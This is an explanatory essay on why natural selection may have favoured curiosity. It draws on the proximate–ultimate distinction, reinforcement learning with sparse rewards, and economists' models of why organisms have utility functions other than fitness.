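# Why evolution may have favoured curiosity: rare rewards and the gap between genetic fitness and what organisms want

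## What is curiosity, and what has to be explained about it?

Curiosity is the desire to explore or to find something out when no practical gain is in view. Psychologists have studied it in people and other animals since the late nineteenth century but have not agreed on a definition. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, describe an intrinsic desire to explore the unknown, "even when there is no apparent reason to do so". Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The Psychology and Neuroscience of Curiosity*, define it more loosely as a drive for information, which animals want much as they want food and water. Evolutionary explanations try to say why natural selection would have produced such a desire. One proposes that the events that matter for survival and reproduction are too rare and come too late for an animal to learn what it needs to know from them, so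 selection favoured individuals that found exploring rewarding in itself.

A three-year-old who has had lunch and is safe at home picks up a toy car, shakes it, pulls off a wheel and spends twenty minutes trying to get at whatever rattles inside. Small children do this all day. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) quotes the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who describe children picking things up, smelling them, tasting them, throwing them across the room and asking what they are. Adults climb mountains and whittle wood with as little material benefit.

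The child uses energy during the twenty minutes. Small parts can choke her, and an ancestral child absorbed in an object was not watching for predators. In return she gets no food, and nothing that bears on whether she will one day have children. She learns something about wheels, but she doesn't know what use that knowledge has, and much of it will never be useful. An account of curiosity therefore has to explain why exploring feels worth doing before any use for it has turned up.

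### Fitness, adaptation and two kinds of "why"

In biology, fitness is an organism's expected success in leaving descendants, or copies of its genes, compared with others in its population. Because fitness is expected rather than actual success, two identical deer are equally fit even if lightning kills one before it breeds and the other leaves ten fawns.

An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of ancestors who had it. The chapter *Adaptation* (2008), from a Cambridge companion to the philosophy of biology, gives a more exact definition by the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which a trait is an adaptation for a task if it became common because selection favoured it for helping to perform that task. Both definitions depend on what the trait did in the past. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, give the examples of the eye-blink reflex, which exists because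 it protected ancestral eyes, and the human appendix, which they count as an adaptation that no longer helps its owner. Evidence that curious children do well at school today, or that curiosity gets people killed, would therefore not settle whether curiosity is an adaptation. Curiosity might also have spread as a side effect of something else, such as a large brain, in which case it is not an adaptation for anything.

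"Why did she take the car apart?" has at least two good answers, and biologists have a standard example for distinguishing them. Mayr (1961) asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire flew south on the night of 25 August, and he listed four causes. The bird eats insects and would starve there in winter. Its species has evolved a genetic constitution that makes it respond to the right cues, while the screech owl nesting next to it lacks this constitution and stays. The days had shortened past a certain length, making the bird ready to migrate. Finally, a cold air mass arrived on the 25th. Mayr called the shortening days and the cold air, acting on the bird's physiology, the proximate causes, and the lack of winter food and the inherited disposition the ultimate causes.

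A proximate explanation identifies the mechanism that produces a trait now, and an ultimate explanation gives the reason selection favoured it. The two do not compete, though people often argue as if they did. Mayr's example was the physiologist Jacques Loeb, who set aside the idea that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land, because feeding thyroid gland to a very young tadpole makes the legs grow at once. The thyroid finding is correct, but it does not show whether growing legs is an adaptation to life on land. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, hold that a proper understanding of behaviour needs both kinds of explanation.

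Haig (2013), in *Proximate and ultimate causes*, recommends dropping the term "ultimate cause" because biologists use it both for a trait's history and for what the trait is for. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen's four questions separate these meanings. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, classes two as proximate (how the mechanism works, and how it develops in the individual) and two as evolutionary (how the trait arose over the history of the lineage, and what its adaptive significance is). The rare-rewards explanation of curiosity addresses its adaptive significance, not when it originated or where in the brain it is located.

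"Because it is fun" is a proximate answer about the child and the car, while "because ancestors who found such things fun left more descendants" is an ultimate one. The ultimate answer does not require the child to care about descendants. Similarly, *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* describes Mayr's view that biologists can explain the warbler's flight without assuming the bird has the goal of reproducing. The bird is an adaptation executor, which means it runs evolved mechanisms whether or not they raise its fitness today.

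Some of those mechanisms leave much of an animal's behaviour unspecified. A young cowbird, raised in the nest of a sparrow or warbler, seeks out other cowbirds as soon as it is independent, although it has never seen one. A newly hatched gosling follows the first moving object it can. Mayr used these examples to show that selection can fix a behaviour in detail or fix only a way of acquiring it. If curiosity is an adaptation, it is of the second kind, and we need some theory of learning to say what selection would have had to fix.

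### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a learner can improve its behaviour by trial and error. It grew partly out of experiments on animals and is now mostly a branch of computer science. Barto, one of its founders, warns that it is, with some exceptions, a collection of tools for artificial systems and leaves out much about animal motivation. Still, some of its basic algorithms behave much like the brain's dopamine-producing neurons, and its vocabulary makes the evolutionary argument much easier to state.

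The set-up has few parts. At each step the learner, or agent, finds itself in some state and takes an action. It lands in a new state and receives a number, the reward signal. The reward function is the rule that assigns those numbers to situations or actions. The agent does not choose this rule; it adjusts its policy, meaning its habits of doing this or that in each state, so as to collect as much reward as it can over the future. Usually later rewards count for less, so that the quantity to maximise is

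r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps further off counts for a little over a third of an immediate one.

In many problems nearly all the rewards are zero, and something other than zero arrives only at the end of a long run of correct actions. These are sparse rewards. The usual remedy is a value function, which is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state onwards. After every step the agent corrects its estimate for the state it has just left:

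V(old state) ← V(old state) + α [ r + γV(new state) − V(old state) ]

The term in brackets is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before, and α sets how far the agent moves its estimate towards the new figure.

Suppose a young animal walks from a path to a stream to a bush, where it eats berries worth a reward of 1. Every place starts with a value of zero, the learning rate α is 0.5 and the discount factor γ is 0.9. After the first trip, only the bush has gained value, rising to 0.5. On the second trip the stream rises to 0.225, because it led to a place that already had value. On the third the path rises to about 0.1. The prediction moves back one place per trip, and reaching the stream has become mildly rewarding. If the route had twenty places, the first would gain nothing until the twentieth successful trip. Faster algorithms exist, but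 even they can't pass any credit back to earlier places until the animal has found berries for the first time.

### Primary, learned, intrinsic and extrinsic reward

The berries are a primary reward because the animal evolved to find eating them rewarding and doesn't have to learn to. The stream is a learned (or secondary) reward because it became rewarding by predicting a primary one. Primary rewards come from the reward function and learned ones from the value function. The value function can also track things that the reward function cannot. As Barto points out, selection can make an animal like features that have marked food for many generations, but it cannot make the animal like one particular spot unless food was there generation after generation. Otherwise, the animal has to find the spot through its own learning.

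Clark Hull's drive theory, among the most influential accounts of motivation in the mid-twentieth century, treated the reward for exploring as learned. In his theory all motivation came from bodily needs such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain, or from things an animal had learned to associate with meeting them. A child would enjoy opening boxes because boxes had once held biscuits. Barto gives two reasons why most psychologists abandoned this view. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had time for the many pairings with primary reward that such learning would need. And a learned reward fades unless the primary reward keeps following it, whereas the chance to explore remains rewarding. These facts make it hard to believe that all curiosity is learned, though Barto allows that learned reward may drive some of what looks like curiosity.

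*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, treats the reward for exploring as primary rather than learned. It calls primary rewards extrinsic when they are for events closely tied to survival or reproduction, such as eating, and intrinsic when they are for activities only remotely linked to fitness, such as exploring, playing or learning. The difference is one of degree. Sex is more closely linked to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. Other writers draw the line elsewhere, which causes confusion. Psychologists often call pay and school grades extrinsic, though these are largely learned rewards, and Modirshanechi and colleagues use the word for any gains and penalties an experimenter sets. The term "intrinsic motivation" goes back to Harry Harlow, who in 1950 applied it to monkeys that worked for hours at mechanical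 puzzles without being given a reward.

Barto and Singh and colleagues both reject the idea that extrinsic rewards come from outside the animal and intrinsic ones from inside. Every reward signal arises in the nervous system, including the one that makes eating a berry rewarding. The effect of food also depends on the animal's inner state. In an experiment that Barto describes, rats that had learned to run down an alley for food while hungry slowed down immediately when the experimenter tested them well fed. Curiosity also depends on things outside the child, who needs something like the toy car to be curious about. The difference, if there is one, is in the kind of inner state involved. Whether a rattle is intriguing depends more on the child's memories and expectations than on her blood sugar.

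### Novelty-seeking, curiosity and play

Three related terms need to be distinguished, although one behaviour can fit all three. Novelty-seeking is a preference for things an animal has encountered rarely or not for a long time. It can be close to a reflex. Modirshanechi and colleagues report that mice start sniffing in response to new sounds and lights as well as new smells, and that such responses fade after a few repetitions. Avoidance of new things is also well documented, and an animal may approach one new object but avoid another.

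Curiosity is a desire for information, and its object need not be new. A reader who already knows every suspect in a detective story still wants to learn who did it. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne called this specific curiosity, the wish for a particular piece of information, and contrasted it with diversive curiosity, the restless search for any stimulation at all. Many researchers don't count seeking information for an immediate strategic purpose, such as paying for a tip before placing a bet, as curiosity. That fits everyday speech, but Kidd and Hayden point out that the distinction is hard for an observer to apply. A monkey that works for a chance to look around may be curious, or it may expect to see something useful, and it cannot tell us which.

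Play is even harder to define. Berlyne used the term "ludic behavior" for behaviour with no biological function that observers can clearly recognise. Oddly, this means an activity would stop being play once somebody discovered its use. Still, the definition does fit some play. A child going down the same slide for the thirtieth time is playing, though she is hardly seeking novelty and probably isn't seeking information either.

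### The sparse-reward argument

Much of the reasoning in the evolutionary explanation comes from Singh and colleagues and from Barto. The full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. Selection acts on reproduction. An inherited trait spreads when its bearers leave more descendants than others do, whatever those bearers feel or want.
2. Organisms cannot learn from fitness itself. The final count of an animal's descendants comes in after its death, too late to correct anything it did.
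3. Extrinsic rewards are too rare to fill the gap. Meals, escapes and matings come seldom, or only after many correct steps, and most actions bring no signal at all.
4. Planning does not fill the gap either. An animal cannot work out which knowledge it will need in a world it does not yet know.
5. Exploring yields knowledge and skill that pay later, in food found, dangers avoided or mates won.
6. So individuals who enjoyed exploring for its own sake left more descendants, and the enjoyment spread.

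Every premise can fail. The first is the safest, but it helps the argument only if ancestral animals differed in how much they liked exploring and passed the difference on. The second is open to the objection that fitness is partly visible, since a parent can see its living young and a person can understand reproduction and count children. The third looks doubtful for a grazing animal that eats at almost every step, and in other species learned rewards can bridge some of the distance to a reward. The fourth could fail if an animal understood its world well enough to explore for the sake of later meals, without liking exploration itself. The fifth could fail because exploring can kill, and what an animal learns from it may never be useful. Barto claims a benefit only for exploration that is "appropriately cautious".

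The conclusion could also be false even if all five premises are true, because an animal can explore without enjoying it. Kidd and Hayden describe how the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, searches nearby for about fifteen minutes on a new patch and then abruptly makes long, directed moves elsewhere. Searching this way gives the worm information and serves it better in the long run than heading for the smell of food. A network of three neurons could plausibly produce this behaviour.

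## Why do organisms not simply want as many descendants as possible?

A roundworm may want nothing at all, but animals that do want things want food, warmth, sex, company or the chance to explore something new. This is puzzling if selection favours traits only for their effect on descendants. An animal that wanted only descendants would eat, court and explore exactly when doing so raised the number it could expect. It would not need to like food, and it would not be curious, because a new object would interest it only as a possible means to more young. We therefore need to know why selection made anything other than having descendants enjoyable before asking why it made exploring enjoyable.

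### Executing adaptations

The argument that organisms are adaptation executors comes mainly from evolutionary psychology. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) point out that an animal has all its genes at conception, and that selection assembled them in earlier generations, before the animal faced its own conditions. Selection happening now will change only later generations. So when an animal does something that raises its fitness, and not by accident, it does so because it has a mechanism that worked for its ancestors and its surroundings are similar enough to theirs. Like Mayr's warbler, the animal need not have reproduction as a goal.

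Taste is a simple example. When sugar and fat were scarce, people who liked them ate more of them and, over many generations, left more descendants. Those descendants inherited sensors on the tongue that connect to the brain's learning machinery and make them want more of whatever tasted sweet or fatty last time. The sensors respond to molecules in the mouth, not to how many children the eater will have. Ice cream contains more sugar and fat together than anything people's ancestors ate, and people enjoy it whether or not it is good for them. If they wanted only descendants, they would have little interest in it unless they were starving.

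If we see people as adaptation executors, we explain why a woman salts her eggs by asking what mechanism makes salt taste good, and how well it matched the need for salt and the supply of it where her ancestors lived. We would ask how the salt adds to her descendants only if we saw her as a fitness maximiser. Some of her mechanisms do pursue goals, but the goals are things like keeping warm or protecting a baby.

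Tooby and Cosmides think the view that organisms want as many descendants as possible comes from confusing selection with the minds it produces. Both selection and a mind pursuing a goal work through feedback, so it is easy to slide from "selection favours whatever leaves more descendants" to "animals try to leave more descendants". The argument against this view does not require the stronger claim that no computing system could have fitness as its goal, since a person can decide to have as many children as possible and plan accordingly. But it is doubtful that an ancestral animal could have known enough to pursue that goal well.

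Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, points out that an adaptation need not be adaptive, that is, raise fitness now. The human taste for sugar is an adaptation even if it does harm today. Symons therefore thinks that counting offspring is a poor way to find adaptations. The lens of the eye plainly focuses light on the retina, and comparing the family sizes of people with good and bad eyesight would not make this any clearer. Counting can also mislead. Even if fever fights infection, the animals with the highest fevers may leave the fewest young because they were the sickest to begin with. Symons follows the biologist Alan Grafen in treating fitness as a property of a design, not of the individual animal.

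Symons's most striking example comes from Bailey's fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa. About half the men and a third of the women smoked tobacco or cannabis, both recent arrivals. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked home the same day with a twelve-hour supply. Smoking damaged their health, and heavy smokers passed up chances to earn food and goods, even though men with more goods were more likely to obtain wives. Symons sees no reason to expect smoking to raise fitness, and he treats the drugs as a clue to the brain mechanisms they act on, whereas a researcher who expects behaviour to be adaptive has to look for some hidden benefit.

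### Does it matter whether behaviour pays now?

Many biologists and anthropologists study whether behaviour is adaptive in the present. Austin Hughes, whom Tooby and Cosmides quote as an opponent, thought that explaining present behaviour by past advantages was a weak method. Widespread behaviour affects fitness today, and he thought a biological explanation should address those effects. Robin Dunbar, whom they also quote, suggested that social systems vary within a species because its members apply a single deep rule, such as rearing as many offspring to maturity as possible, in different circumstances.

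Sterelny's *From fitness to utility* gives a sympathetic account of human behavioural ecology, the part of this research that studies humans. A mother among the !Kung, a foraging people, has to move when her group moves, and she cannot look after a second child until the first can travel unaided. Human behavioural ecologists explain the spacing of !Kung births as a good choice under those limits. The behaviour of Meriam turtle hunters is harder to explain by the distant past. According to one well-known study, they gain mainly status from the hunt, rather than calories. They live partly in a cash economy and use shop-bought equipment, and the custom may be quite new. If hunting turtles raises their fitness, an ancient adaptation for hunting turtles cannot be the reason.

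An adaptation executor could still behave like this, provided it inherited a liking for esteem and an ability to learn what earns it. Sterelny comes close to saying so. He points out that the models of human behavioural ecology describe outcomes without describing how people think, and that they assume people's motives already track fitness. !Kung women plan to have well-fed, well-behaved children rather than to maximise their surviving grandchildren, but those who succeed tend to have more surviving grandchildren too.

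This suggests that "executor" and "maximiser" can both be true because they explain different things. A chess program executes instructions, which explains how it plays. It also picks the moves that most improve its position, which explains why it has those instructions. Similarly, executing adaptations is the proximate explanation of what an organism does, and their tendency to raise fitness is the ultimate one. The reply is right about this, but the two descriptions make different predictions once surroundings change. A fitness maximiser would leave the ice cream that an adaptation executor would eat. We could still call the woman a maximiser by saying that she maximises fitness according to expectations that held in her ancestors' world, but then almost anything she did would count as maximising. The record of fitness-maximising models is roughly what we would expect if people are executors.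 Sterelny observes that these models have given real insight into small traditional societies but have barely featured in explanations of life in large modern ones, with mate choice as a possible exception.

The executor view explains how animals can get by without wanting descendants, but not why the animals that did want them lost out. An animal that aimed at fitness and was good at it would, by definition, have left more descendants than one with a collection of tastes. Economists have tried to explain why such animals did not prevail.

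### Births are too few to learn from

Economists describe wants with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Here it plays the same role as a reward function. Economists often compare selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to a manager. The owner cannot watch the daily business, so she sets the manager's pay to make him want what she wants. In biology, the owner's "choice" stands for the long-run result of mutation and selection, which nobody chooses.

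Animals may have wants, rather than a fixed response to every situation, partly because wants let them compare options. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) gives an example. Suppose an animal may meet any two of N foods and has to pick the better one. A separate instruction for each pair would require N(N − 1)/2 instructions, or 4,950 for 100 foods. Giving each food a value and picking the higher one needs only 100 values. Values also help when surroundings change too fast for selection to follow. *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (Robson, 2001) shows this with a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose payoffs the chooser doesn't know at first. If individuals have a utility function based on how fast each outcome produces expected offspring, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to whatever payoffs they face, without forming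 beliefs about probabilities.

The individual could in principle skip the food values and watch how many offspring each option brings. Robson's objection is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, work through a case with two options:

| | 1 offspring | 2 offspring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/3 |
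| Option B | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |

An animal that doesn't know these chances tries each option once, then commits to whichever gave more offspring, choosing at random if they gave the same. A gives more with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The two tie with probability 4/9, and the animal chooses A in half of those ties. It therefore settles on A two times in three and makes the wrong choice otherwise, whereas an animal with an inherited preference for A always chooses correctly.

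After the trial, the experimenters average 14/9 offspring per breeding attempt, against 5/3 for the animals that simply like A. On those averages alone, the animals that like A would double their numbers relative to the experimenters in about ten generations. Even an animal that tried each option ten times, producing thirty young on average, would still commit to the wrong option about 6 per cent of the time. Few mammals could breed that many times before choosing. An inherited preference in effect draws on the experience of a great many ancestors instead of one animal's.

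Parents can see their young, but the number of offspring is too small and noisy to show which food or which valley was better. Robson compares the solution, a liking for things such as food, to the way the chess computer Deep Blue evaluated positions. Deep Blue could look only a limited number of moves ahead, so it gave each player a score based on the pieces left and the state of the position. A queen has a high value because having one has usually been associated with winning. On this view, food is like the queen, since an animal that likes food for its own sake doesn't have to trace its effects to the birth of grandchildren.

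The argument holds only if the better option stays better for many generations. If A and B swapped ranks every few years, ancestors' experience would be worthless and even a single trial would beat an inherited preference. The argument therefore works best for things like nutrients, whose effects on the body are stable. Robson also assumes that utility came before much intelligence, partly because the brain's reward centres lie in evolutionarily old structures. Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objects that Robson's scenarios overlook several ideas and distinctions from other evolutionary theorising, and that taking these seriously gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour. The small-sample point is a matter of arithmetic and holds for any animal with few offspring and no better source of information.

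### Pleasure as a correction

Many animals can see that a rival is near or that the season is dry, and can roughly estimate how much eating will benefit them. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an agent that makes such estimates and gets them partly wrong.

The agent faces one option, such as food that a rival is guarding, and accepts or rejects it. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, where success means surviving long enough to reproduce. If it rejects, it succeeds with probability q. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure 0, and the act of accepting brings a pleasure y whatever happens afterwards. The true gain from accepting is Δ = p − q. The agent sees only noisy signals of p and q, turns them into estimates by one fixed rule, and arrives at an estimated gain, δ. For reproduction, the best policy would be

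accept when Δ > 0

but what the agent actually does is

accept when y + δ > 0

To find the pleasure that selection would favour, imagine raising y by a tiny amount. Nearly all choices stay as they were. The only ones that change are those where the agent was on the point of accepting, with δ just below −y, and these turn from rejection into acceptance. If the true gain in such cases averages more than zero, the extra pleasure produces more successes, and agents with a higher y spread. If it averages less than zero, agents with a lower y do better. There is nothing left to improve when

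E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

or in words, when the true gain averages zero among the cases in which the agent is indifferent. Samuelson and Swinkels assume for this result that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true gain on average.

Suppose the estimate is always 0.1 too low, so that Δ = δ + 0.1. The condition then gives y = 0.1, and the agent accepts when δ is above −0.1, which is exactly when the true gain is above zero. It therefore makes every choice correctly, even though its estimates are still wrong. For example, a true gain of 0.04 looks to the agent like a loss of 0.06, but the pleasure outweighs that loss, so it accepts. A true loss of 0.04 looks like a loss of 0.14, which the pleasure doesn't outweigh, so it declines.

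Now suppose that the estimate is 0.1 too low in half the cases and 0.3 too low in the other half, and that the agent can't tell which is which. The true gain at any δ then averages δ + 0.2, so the best y is 0.2. With that pleasure, the agent wrongly accepts options with δ between −0.2 and −0.1 when the estimate is 0.1 too low, and wrongly rejects options with δ between −0.3 and −0.2 when it is 0.3 too low. Lowering y towards 0.1 reduces the wrong acceptances but adds wrong rejections, and raising it towards 0.3 does the reverse, so no single value corrects every choice.

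The best y depends on the agent's error at the point of indifference, which can differ from its average error. Suppose the true gain averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. If most options look very good, with δ around 0.6, the true gain is around 0.4 and the agent is usually too optimistic. Selection still favours making the agent like the option more, because when δ is −0.1 the true gain is 0.05, and the agent turns down options it should take. The best y here is 0.2, and it grows as the agent's estimates become less informative about a worthwhile option. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can go without blinking for more than a few seconds, since a person is unlikely ever to have reliable information that blinking is a bad idea.

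Pleasure can't make up for all missing knowledge. In another example in the paper, the chance of success after accepting varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance after rejecting is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is pure noise. The best y is 1/3. Calculating the success rates gives 50 per cent for an agent that takes no pleasure in accepting, about 52.5 per cent for one with the best y, and about 55.6 per cent for one that knows everything, so the pleasure recovers less than half of the success lost to ignorance.

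Samuelson and Swinkels argue that selection shapes likings instead of improving the estimates themselves because likings are much easier to adjust than knowledge. If some animals like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the effects of carrots are. An inborn understanding of vitamin A would need a far larger set of coordinated changes. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete account of basic grammar, of which people do seem to have some inborn knowledge, would fit in a couple of dozen pages, whereas a summary of what is known about nutrition would take thousands. An animal also cannot learn quickly enough from its own births which nutrients help.

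Selection can do better than a fixed liking for something if a visible feature of the situation is correlated with the size of the organism's errors of judgement. Samuelson and Swinkels think that this explains temptation. Hunters may have judged the dangers of a particular trip quite well, because game and weather change visibly. They would have judged the risk of famine badly, because years of plenty don't guarantee another. Selection would therefore favour letting a hunter's own estimate decide whether he set out, while pushing him harder towards meat that was already in front of him. A fixed liking for meat can't do both, but if he also feels worse for leaving visible food uneaten, he gets the extra push only when the food is there. On this account, the temptation people avoid by putting the cashews back in the cupboard before dinner is an adaptation that would have been useful in the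 environment where it evolved.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that pleasures make up the difference between estimated and true gains. They object to a further conclusion, which they find in the economists' work, that the pleasure of an act should be unrelated to its value for fitness. They argue that errors of estimation need not be random. If animals underrate good acts and overrate bad ones, the corrections will make good acts pleasant and bad ones unpleasant, as most people would expect. The logic is sound, but the objection applies only partly to Samuelson and Swinkels, who say themselves that options with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility.

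Korb and Brumley also ran simulations on a grid of 41 by 41 cells, where agents chose between two acts and passed on their utilities with small mutations. Over sets of 30 runs, the correlation between utility and number of offspring averaged about −0.012, 0 or +0.012, depending on the settings. The first and last are statistically significant but tiny. They are also weak evidence about gap-filling. In the setting with the positive correlation, the agents' estimates for both acts were 0.01 too low, so the errors cancelled and there was no gap to fill. All agents in a run faced the same chances repeatedly, so any utility large enough to produce the right choice worked as well as any other. That would also explain why, in a second experiment, utilities rose to an average of about 0.74 even where the agents' predictions were accurate and, according to the theory, no pleasure was needed. A fairer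 test would give agents options of varying value, so that too much pleasure could put them at a disadvantage.

Korb and Brumley's account of the order of events is more useful. They propose that feelings came first, because an animal can act on a feeling without memory or learning. At that stage there were no estimates to correct, and animals that disliked what was good for them died out. Prediction evolved later, in animals that already had sensible likings. If this is right, the taste for food did not begin as a correction to an estimate, although it may work as one now. Korb and Brumley admit that their account is speculative.

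### What selection "knows"

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, pleasure is a rough repair. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a preliminary draft, describe conditions under which it can be a perfect one. They divide the relevant information into two parts. One part, s, concerns features of the world that stayed the same over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. Selection "knows" s in the sense that individuals with the wrong utility function for it left fewer descendants. The other part, t, is local, such as where the prey is today, and only the individual has it. Rayo and Robson show that, under certain assumptions, the individual will make the best choice in the light of both if it maximises the expected value of

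utility = offspring + α(x, s)

where x is what it does. The added term α makes some actions attractive or unattractive in themselves, and it carries the information that the individual lacks. (Their paper writes y for offspring, which has nothing to do with the pleasure y above.)

Their simplest example gives the term an exact form. Let the best amount of some food to eat be an unknown number, and let fitness fall with the square of the distance from it. Ancestral experience points to s and the individual's own observations to t. The best choice is a weighted average, λs + (1 − λ)t, where λ is the share of the total precision that comes from ancestral experience. The utility function that produces this choice is

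utility = offspring − [λ/(1 − λ)] (x − s)²

If ancestral experience suggests eating 10 units, the individual's own evidence suggests 6, and ancestral experience is three times as precise, then λ is 0.75 and the best amount is 9. An individual that cared only about offspring would follow its own evidence and eat 6. The second term adds a dislike of straying from 10, with a weight of 3, which raises the amount it chooses to 9. The individual doesn't need to know why it likes eating more than seems sensible. As its own evidence improves, λ shrinks and this preference matters less.

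Rayo and Robson illustrate this with a walk across Baffin Island. Walkers there worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are more dangerous overall because walkers meet many more of them. Ancestral experience is a precise guide to the danger of large, sharp-toothed animals, and there is seldom a good reason to approach one. Whether to cross a river depends on the river and what lies beyond it, so the walker's own judgment is a better guide than any inherited feeling.

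The result requires fairly strong assumptions. For instance, a higher value of the unknown state must always make it worthwhile to do more of every action. The individual must also calculate expected offspring correctly from the information it has, which would be difficult for a mouse. The formula also seems to clash with the executor view, since it includes a desire for offspring. Rayo and Robson note that the split between the two terms isn't unique. Because offspring depend on what the individual does and on the state of the world, one could rewrite the same utility without mentioning offspring. The behaviour would be identical, so the model can't be used to determine whether the animal has descendants in mind. It better explains why utility contains something besides offspring than why offspring seem to be missing as a goal in most animals. Robson's small-sample argument explains that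 absence more directly.

### A taste for food and a taste for novelty

A perfectly informed agent would want only descendants. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, its estimates would need no correction, so the best y would be zero. In Rayo and Robson's model, it would already know s, and its utility could equal its number of offspring. It would eat because it understood how food helps it reproduce, and it would open a box when the chance of learning something useful outweighed the time and danger. Any extra desire to eat or explore would sometimes make it do too much of either. Both desires therefore depend on the agent being imperfectly informed, but the models explain one better than the other.

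Inborn desires evolved for things like food. Sugar has supplied energy in every generation, but an animal has too few offspring to learn from their births how much that energy matters to reproduction. Taste receptors can detect sugar, so selection only has to set how strongly the animal likes it.

New things have little in common except that the animal hasn't met them before. One may be a berry and another a snake, and most are of no use. Robson treats novelty as a difficulty that utility helps an animal to handle. An animal that likes sweetness can judge a fruit none of its ancestors ever saw, without liking the fruit for being new. It has to try the fruit, just as it has to try the options in a bandit problem, but it may do so only because it likes food. Robson cites an experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of a reward.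 The birds gave up some reward early on to find out which was better, and came within 5 per cent of the highest theoretical payoff. They could have done this without enjoying the exploration itself.

Exploring also brings any benefits through later choices, whereas the agents in Samuelson and Swinkels's model and in Rayo and Robson's make only one choice. One can extend Samuelson and Swinkels's model by counting the later benefits as part of the true gain. Suppose an animal sees that the risk in turning over a log lowers its chance of success by 0.02 and expects nothing in return, but what it learns about logs will raise its chance by 0.05 over the rest of its life. Its estimate of the gain is then 0.05 too low, and a pleasure of 0.05 in turning over logs would correct it. Curiosity could have originated this way, but only if the animal overlooks benefits more than dangers. If it overlooked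 dangers more, the same reasoning would give it a dislike of new things.

Samuelson and Swinkels describe a case of the second sort. Suppose that walking into a swamp with poisonous snakes carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite, and that a walker who isn't bitten notices nothing. Eating a poisonous mushroom kills 2 people in 1,000 and makes the rest sick. The mushroom is twice as deadly per encounter, but nearly everyone who eats it survives and learns to stop. The walker learns nothing from a safe crossing, and has about a 30 per cent chance of dying within a year of daily crossings. Selection should therefore favour a stubborn fear of snakes and leave people freer to try mushrooms. An unfamiliar thing may be dangerous in either way, and an animal often can't tell which until it goes closer.

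## Why might food, safety and sex be too rare as rewards to learn from?

An animal born with a liking for food still has to learn how to get it. It can learn from eating only after it has found food, and it then has to work out which of its many earlier actions led to the meal, a problem called credit assignment. Finding food and assigning credit both get harder when a meal takes more steps to reach, and an animal that acts at random may never find food at all.

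### Ten steps to a meal

Suppose the food lies at the end of ten steps. At each step the animal can do four things, only one of which takes it further, and any mistake puts it back at the start. An animal that acts at random gets all ten steps right with probability (1/4)¹⁰, so on average it needs

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

attempts. Most attempts end after an action or two, so this comes to about 1.4 million actions. At ten seconds an action and twelve hours a day, the search would take more than ten months, and the animal would starve long before the end.

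Now suppose the animal remembers where each action led and prefers actions it hasn't tried. Testing one option at the first step takes one action, testing one at the second takes two, and so on, because the animal has to walk there from the start. Testing all four options at all ten steps therefore takes at most

4 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 220

actions, or about 37 minutes. (The true worst case is 175, because after a correct action the animal can carry on without going back.) With twenty steps, the random animal would need about a trillion attempts and the exploring one at most 840 actions.

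Computer scientists call this kind of problem a combination lock. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it back at least to Koenig and Simmons. As with the berries, the learner's estimates stay at zero until its first complete success, so the random animal is no more likely to succeed on its 900,000th attempt than on its first. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows more generally that the time needed to learn by mostly random exploration can grow exponentially with the number of steps, while suitable methods of deliberate exploration need only polynomial time. A milder penalty for mistakes doesn't help much. *Curious Explorer* (2021) uses a test problem in which a wrong action takes the learner back one step instead of all the way. With ten steps and four options at each, an animal acting at random would still need about 177,000 actions.

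Once an animal has found the right action at each of the first six steps, it has to repeat those actions to reach anything new at the seventh. A preference for untried actions is not enough to make it do so if the preference applies only to the place where the animal is standing. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term "deep exploration" for choosing an action partly because of what it will allow the learner to find out later.

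The figure of 220 also depends on several conditions. The right actions have to stay the same and work reliably, since a single failure wouldn't rule out an action that worked only half the time. The only penalty for a mistake has to be a walk, and the animal has to remember up to forty actions and their results. Most importantly, the animal has to be able to tell that it has moved on. Exploring works so well in the example because every correct action leads somewhere recognisably new. A thief facing a lock with ten dials, each with four positions, can't tell when he has nine of them right, so he'll need more than 500,000 attempts on average, even if he never repeats a combination.

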